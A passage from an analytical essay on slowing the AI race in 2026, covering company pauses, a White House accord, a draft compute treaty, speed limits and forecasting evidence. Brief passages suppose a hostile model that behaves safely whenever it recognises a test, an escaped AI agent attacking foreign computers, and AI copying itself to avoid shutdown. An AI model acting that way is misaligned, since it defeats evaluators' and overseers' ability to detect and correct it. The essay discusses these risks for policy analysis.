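2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

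Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators do not slow a company down, but without something like them, rivals could not trust its promise to slow down.

The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. Altman then endorsed the essay and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026). Neither proposed a limit or a date. No joint pause followed, though Anthropic had begun work with its evaluators by late November.

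### The White House and China

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

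Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It does not limit what companies may build or how fast. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method, so one company's clean report may mean less than another's. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and said it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

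Trump described AI as a contest with China that only one side could win. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Restraint is much harder to achieve if a government believes this.

Even so, Washington took a first step with Beijing that month by moving to create a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither measure slows AI development. A hotline is easy to set up, but it works only if each government trusts the other to report honestly. Still, if an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers from American ones, a quick call might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

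### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thought developers could build it safely. The essay proposes a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a rule to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the last rule, the government would block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

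Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the extra six weeks or more to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses.

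Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The delay looks smaller when compared with how much Anthropic had sped up. METR, the evaluator, had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, it would still have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as at its earlier pace.

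Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could tell when pretraining began. Anthropic will also decide for itself whether it has done enough to start. It had mentioned the delay in October in the prospectus for its share sale, warning investors that safety measures might slow it down. The article still accepts that the company probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law is therefore a partial check on such claims, but it doesn't establish whether the extra weeks made the model safer.

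The company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. If a developer loses so little by being cautious, premise 2 is weaker than it looks. But investors may have thought that six weeks would make no difference to who wins.

The biggest sacrifice for the sake of restraint may have come earlier in the year. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. It lost sales, but a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so a late release does not necessarily slow development.

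### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were good enough before they passed each threshold of capability. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably.

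They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asked every leading developer to commit to the same. They also complained that they were making safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies followed. The September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and common standards would spare a careful company that loss. A developer in a stag hunt would see things this way. But the proposal contains no numbers or date, and OpenAI did not promise to stop if its rivals refused. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

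### What kept going

Google joined none of these pauses. It released four Gemini 4 models during the autumn, the last on 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a Google manager, Logan Kilpatrick, as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google's chief executive had signed the White House accord, and several senior people at Google DeepMind had signed the employees' statement, but neither document required the company to slow down.

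The companies that did pause also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before it sold shares to the public for $81 billion. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that questioned how the calls to slow down would affect companies' actions. Slower progress need not mean fewer products, since a developer can sell improved versions of its existing ones, but the money from those sales also helps fund the next generation.

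Competition law is another obstacle, because American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make an agreement with each other.

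People who want less regulation and people who want more have both criticized Amodei's proposed law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that it does nothing to align the officials who would have the power to stop AI. He also thought that established companies would write the rules to shut out newcomers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

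### What a binding agreement would need

MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could check how it was used.

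The two kinds of limit support each other. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice developers might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations but about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who hid a single cluster just below the limit could therefore do little harm. But a hundred such clusters working together could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ in 18 days, so inspectors would also need to track who bought chips and where they went.

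Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit on training computation. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what once took 9 × 10²⁴. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Such research is much harder to police than chips, because the evidence may be a few pages of code or an idea in somebody's head.

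A milder approach would leave the chips running but control what companies use them for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the government could require companies to spend a fixed share of their computing power on serving customers and another on safety research. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses half of them to develop better models. If the law reserved 60 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for safety, the company would have 20,000 left for development instead of 50,000, and it could still earn money. But if its stock of chips doubled every year, it would have more than 50,000 for development again within two years. Inspectors would also have to tell safety research from capabilities research, even though the same experiment can serve both.

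### A speed limit

Amodei's speed limit applies to the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. The table shows how many generations of AI could follow one another in a year if work on each began only after the wait.

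| Time to build the next generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A waiting period slows development far more when each generation takes a week to build than when it takes six months. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four generations a year, however quickly AI did the research. The table overstates the effect, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Developers would also have a reason to make each generation a bigger step, which would leave less chance to notice problems.

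### Measuring progress

A rule based on capability levels needs a measure of capability that every party accepts. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on such a measure and on the monitoring improvements they must make before each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests, and has published its own record as a start.

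Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next at each of *N* points in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*ᵢ, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. If it gives the right word a probability of 1/2 at one point and 1/8 at the next, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had split its probability equally among four words at each point.

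Perplexity is a single number that developers track during pretraining, so they could see a threshold coming before they had a finished product. But it depends on the text used to measure it, so all developers would have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data. It is also a poor measure of abilities that a model picks up later through reinforcement learning, which is where agents learn much of what makes them useful and dangerous. And a developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing, so a limit based on perplexity would need inspectors who could see which models a company had.

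### Bringing in China

If American developers slowed down alone, they would lose some of their lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months, so it would be gone in one to two years if they cut their pace to half that of Chinese developers. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. The United States could therefore probably slow down briefly without an agreement and keep its lead, but not for the decades that alignment might take on MIRI's view.

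Amodei would protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China while seeking an agreement with it. The chip controls might buy time for safety work and give Washington something to bargain with. They might also convince Beijing that the Americans want to win the race and only talk about slowing it.

Britain hopes to bring the two countries together. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would use Britain's year in charge of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check them, and the public should benefit. None of these would limit AI's capabilities. Burnham cited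 a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could outrun human control on its current course. The institute also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

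Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that the plan needs both the United States and China. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In early December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, described the Trump administration as still resistant to international regulation. Burnham was due to take over the G20 from Trump in Miami later that month, and British officials expected private talks then rather than a public push. One person familiar with the discussions wanted something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could agree on standards and pay for inspectors, but it could not restrain the leading American and Chinese developers unless their governments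 joined.

The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until then to act. Christiano estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. If that is right, the compact could come too late.

### Two readings of the record

Someone who expects ruin by default can point out that no government has made any frontier developer stop. Companies chose when to pause, for how long and on what terms, and their rivals kept working. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, not counting the run it kept on hold, and Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks. Amodei himself thinks greatly reducing the risk would take an extra year or two. The people with the most influence over the race also say they are caught in it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath the employees' statement that "no individual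 actor is willing to stop unilaterally". On this reading, developers hold back only when they lose little by it, as one would expect if competition selects against caution.

A critic who expects people to respond to the danger would point to the growth in restraint since 2023, when a famous letter persuaded no leading developer to pause. In the second half of 2026, two of the strongest companies delayed their own training, rival executives endorsed a slowdown, and the American and Chinese governments moved towards a hotline. Most of this came within months of the first serious incident. Gao's remark was also a little too gloomy, since his own employer paused some of its training that summer without waiting for rivals. The critic can add that restraint usually starts small, and that common measures and embedded evaluators would make a larger slowdown possible.

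Other critics do not accept that there was much danger to begin with. Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that suited it. Someone who agrees with Sacks would not see the lack of a binding agreement as a coordination failure, because an unnecessary slowdown would have left everyone worse off. Albergotti himself thought that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that the company's staff were worried but called it hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

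The second reading is right that developers quickly changed their behaviour. This is evidence against the strongest form of premise 3, that rivals will never hold back. But the companies' pauses were short enough for each to stay near the front, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant losing the race.

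## What evidence would tell the views apart

Both optimists and pessimists can find support in the record of 2026. To test their views, we need to know what each one predicts. Most of the disagreement is between three hypotheses:

- **Structural:** ruin is at least 80 per cent likely even if many people try hard to prevent it, because competition defeats their efforts.
- **Conditional:** ruin is more likely than not if nobody changes course, and less than 20 per cent likely if developers and governments do. They could go either way.
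- **Adaptive:** people are at least 80 per cent likely to change course in time as the danger becomes plain, and ruin is therefore unlikely.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but it is hard to separate the hypotheses without numbers. *The lethal reality hypothesis* is structural. MIRI's view is conditional, but only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would meet its condition. Schubert's work on sleepwalk bias supports the adaptive hypothesis. People who think AI would be safe even if developers raced reject premise 4, so they don't need any of the three hypotheses.

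| | Structural | Conditional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Cause alarm, after which the race resumes | Lead to restraint if somebody has a workable plan ready | Bring a stronger response each time |
| Costly restraint | Ends once a rival is about to overtake | Lasts if laws or inspections bind rivals too | Spreads as the danger grows |
| Cheating | Common, and discovered too late | Depends on the quality of inspections | Rare, or soon caught |
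| More capable models | Hide their faults better, despite extra safety work | Become safer only if researchers get more time | Have faults that developers fix about as fast as they appear |

The conditional hypothesis is the hardest to test, because nobody can run history both with and without a change of course. Small cases offer some evidence. For example, if Anthropic's six-week delay clearly improves alignment, that would suggest that extra time helps.

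The structural prediction about warnings resembles what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit password stored in plain text, he argues, it will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords. A competent country would not have made the mistake. But institutions sometimes fail because they have ignored a problem, and then they can improve quickly. After the Titanic sank in 1912, shipping lines soon carried enough lifeboats for everyone.

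### Can the default-ruin view be tested?

The investor Marc Andreessen says that the argument for AI ruin cannot be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his reasoning premise by premise. He argues that claims without testable predictions are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. MIRI's argument avoids this contradiction because the AI it describes understands what people want but pursues something else, so the objection about testing is the more serious one.

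Barnett and colleagues make that complaint in more detail. They think a sound theory of how training shapes motives should make predictions about today's systems, though they do not demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and they have since said that their theory was compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. They could be, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

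One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that logical arguments are also evidence, and that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post by an alignment optimist, agrees that an unfalsifiable claim can still be true, but adds that estimates then depend largely on starting assumptions.

A commenter on another post, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, replied that Carlsmith had already set out the case as a series of premises, which critics can examine one at a time. Engineers judge whether a dam will burst in a similar way, by measuring seepage and the strength of the concrete. The commenter conceded that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

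A decade of little progress despite heavy investment would undermine premise 1. Developers who took expensive precautions and kept their lead would undermine premise 2, and a lasting, verified agreement would undermine premise 3. Premise 4 is harder to test. Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Researchers can already study the first and third, but no safe experiment could fully answer the second.

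The two sides also disagree about how strongly good behaviour in tests supports the claim that a model is safe. Suppose a hostile model reveals its hostility in one test in ten, and a safe model looks hostile by mistake in one test in a hundred. A single bad result then favours hostility by ten to one, while a single clean result favours safety by only 1.1 to one. Pessimists can therefore give more weight to bad behaviour than to good without being inconsistent. But fifty independent clean results favour safety by more than a hundred to one. If the hostile model behaves like a safe one whenever it recognises a test, those fifty results favour safety by only about ten to one when it recognises half the tests, and are no evidence either way when it recognises all of them.

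### How earlier predictions turned out

Yudkowsky predicted in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that no sign short of AGI itself would make everyone agree that it was near. He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought signs of AGI would be more like the smoke, which students usually didn't respond to when the people around them ignored it.

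He supported this with cases of experts who were wrong about their own fields. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and produced one three years later.

Yudkowsky's main prediction has held so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been an alarm if people had widely agreed on what it meant. AI reached that standard in July 2025, but people still disagree about how close AGI is.

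Some of his details look worse. He thought that even in the last couple of years before AGI, people wouldn't dare to say it might be ten years away unless the signs were blatant. But by 2026, employees and leaders of the main companies were publicly warning that AI might soon automate its own development. He also thought there was a substantial chance that few signs would be visible outside a secret project, whereas companies now release new models every few weeks. In a scenario he himself called implausibly specific, he imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before the end, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation, both of which AI can now do.

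Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls a much worse forecast, Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari points out that someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. But that forecast is a reason to give less weight to Yudkowsky's confidence and more to the arguments.

The other side has a poor record on the speed of progress. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Two of them gave tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and the other was a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems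 then scored between 50 and 60 per cent, and one reached 70 within months. Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison, because both sides answer the same questions in advance.

### How far one observation should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For the adaptive and structural hypotheses,

odds after = odds before × P(observation if adaptive) ÷ P(observation if structural).

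Suppose someone thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start of a three-year period. For each of several observations, the table gives illustrative probabilities and what the person should believe after seeing only that one.

| Observation during the period | If structural | If adaptive | Odds for adaptive | Probability of adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company makes a costly voluntary delay | 40% | 80% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
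| Rivals reach a verified agreement | 2% | 30% | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Rivals reach no such agreement | 98% | 70% | 0.71 to 1 | 42% |
| A company publishes a statement of concern | 90% | 95% | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |

The delay is some evidence against the view that competition defeats caution, because developers would seldom give up an advantage if that view were true. It isn't decisive, because even a company in a fierce race may stop briefly to fix a fault. Someone who saw the delay but no agreement would multiply 2 by 0.71 and arrive at 59 per cent, assuming the two observations are independent under each hypothesis.

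A verified agreement would be much stronger evidence because it is hard to fake. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would rely on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip inspections. A government that planned to cheat would have little reason to accept these checks. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Statements of concern are weak evidence for the adaptive hypothesis because a company can gain goodwill from one whether or not it intends to slow down. Ten independent statements would raise the hypothesis's probability only to 63 per cent, and real statements are not independent, because companies copy one another. If no company had published any, that would have been stronger evidence, putting the odds at two to one against the hypothesis.

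The result depends on the probabilities one chooses. Someone who thinks Anthropic lost almost nothing by delaying might give the delay a probability of 70 per cent under the structural hypothesis, and would then end up at only 53 per cent. It is therefore best to write the probabilities down before the event, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome.

Some observations fit all three hypotheses about equally well, including humanity's survival so far, the absence of any sign of alien civilizations and the politeness of today's chatbots. An accident followed by a quick repair could mean that people are learning or only hiding the problem. We would learn more if a developer found a fault it could not quickly fix and kept its work paused while a rival overtook it.

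### What forecasters and researchers expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts over five months. Roughly half were experts on particular threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. They made forecasts individually and in groups over four stages, and the rules rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Despite months of structured argument, the two groups remained almost as far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put it at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent.

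Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. On four tests of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. The experts were less wrong, which supports their view of AI progress but not necessarily their view of extinction.

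Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. People who made better short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks, so the tournament has not shown whose judgment of those risks deserves more trust.

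In April and May 2023, the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. This outcome is narrower than ruin because it excludes a loss of control that people survive. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

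Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both agreed that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because attention to AI risk had grown after GPT-4 came out, which is evidence for the adaptive hypothesis.

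The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so an answer that changed one group's views might have little effect on the other's.

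Neither debate nor near-term questions brought these groups together. This may not be unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, in other fields, only about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had changed, though another 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Surveys show that AI researchers disagree too. Grace and her co-authors surveyed 2,778 of them for AI Impacts in 2023. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Many were unsure, whichever outcome they favoured. For example, 48 per cent of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad ones. Wording affected predicted dates even more. Researchers gave even odds that machines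 would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to do every job only by 2116. This gap suggests that few of them were working from a detailed model of AI progress.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with nearly any goal, which is central to MIRI's case. A low risk estimate from someone who has never heard of that argument is weak evidence against it.

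The institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and other forecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. About a year later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. This fits the pattern of forecasters underestimating AI, though one early success does not refute a forecast of 60 per cent.

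The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Some panellists thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before so many people died, as the adaptive hypothesis predicts.

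These figures cannot be combined with the panel's own probability of rapid progress, because the panel did not give one. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out that a published figure of 23 per cent was not a probability. The figure was the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to say, in 2030, that progress had been rapid.

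Experts and superforecasters largely agree on nearer-term questions. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because the models were already out.

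In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (November 2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, one of the critics from Mechanize, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Although they are on opposite sides, they agreed that the world needs a workable plan either way.

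If such AI arrives before 2029, the odds should shift towards Kokotajlo's view of AI progress by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it doesn't, they should shift towards Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. The two also disagree about whether the good behaviour of today's AI is reliable evidence that far more capable systems would treat people well, and neither result would settle that.
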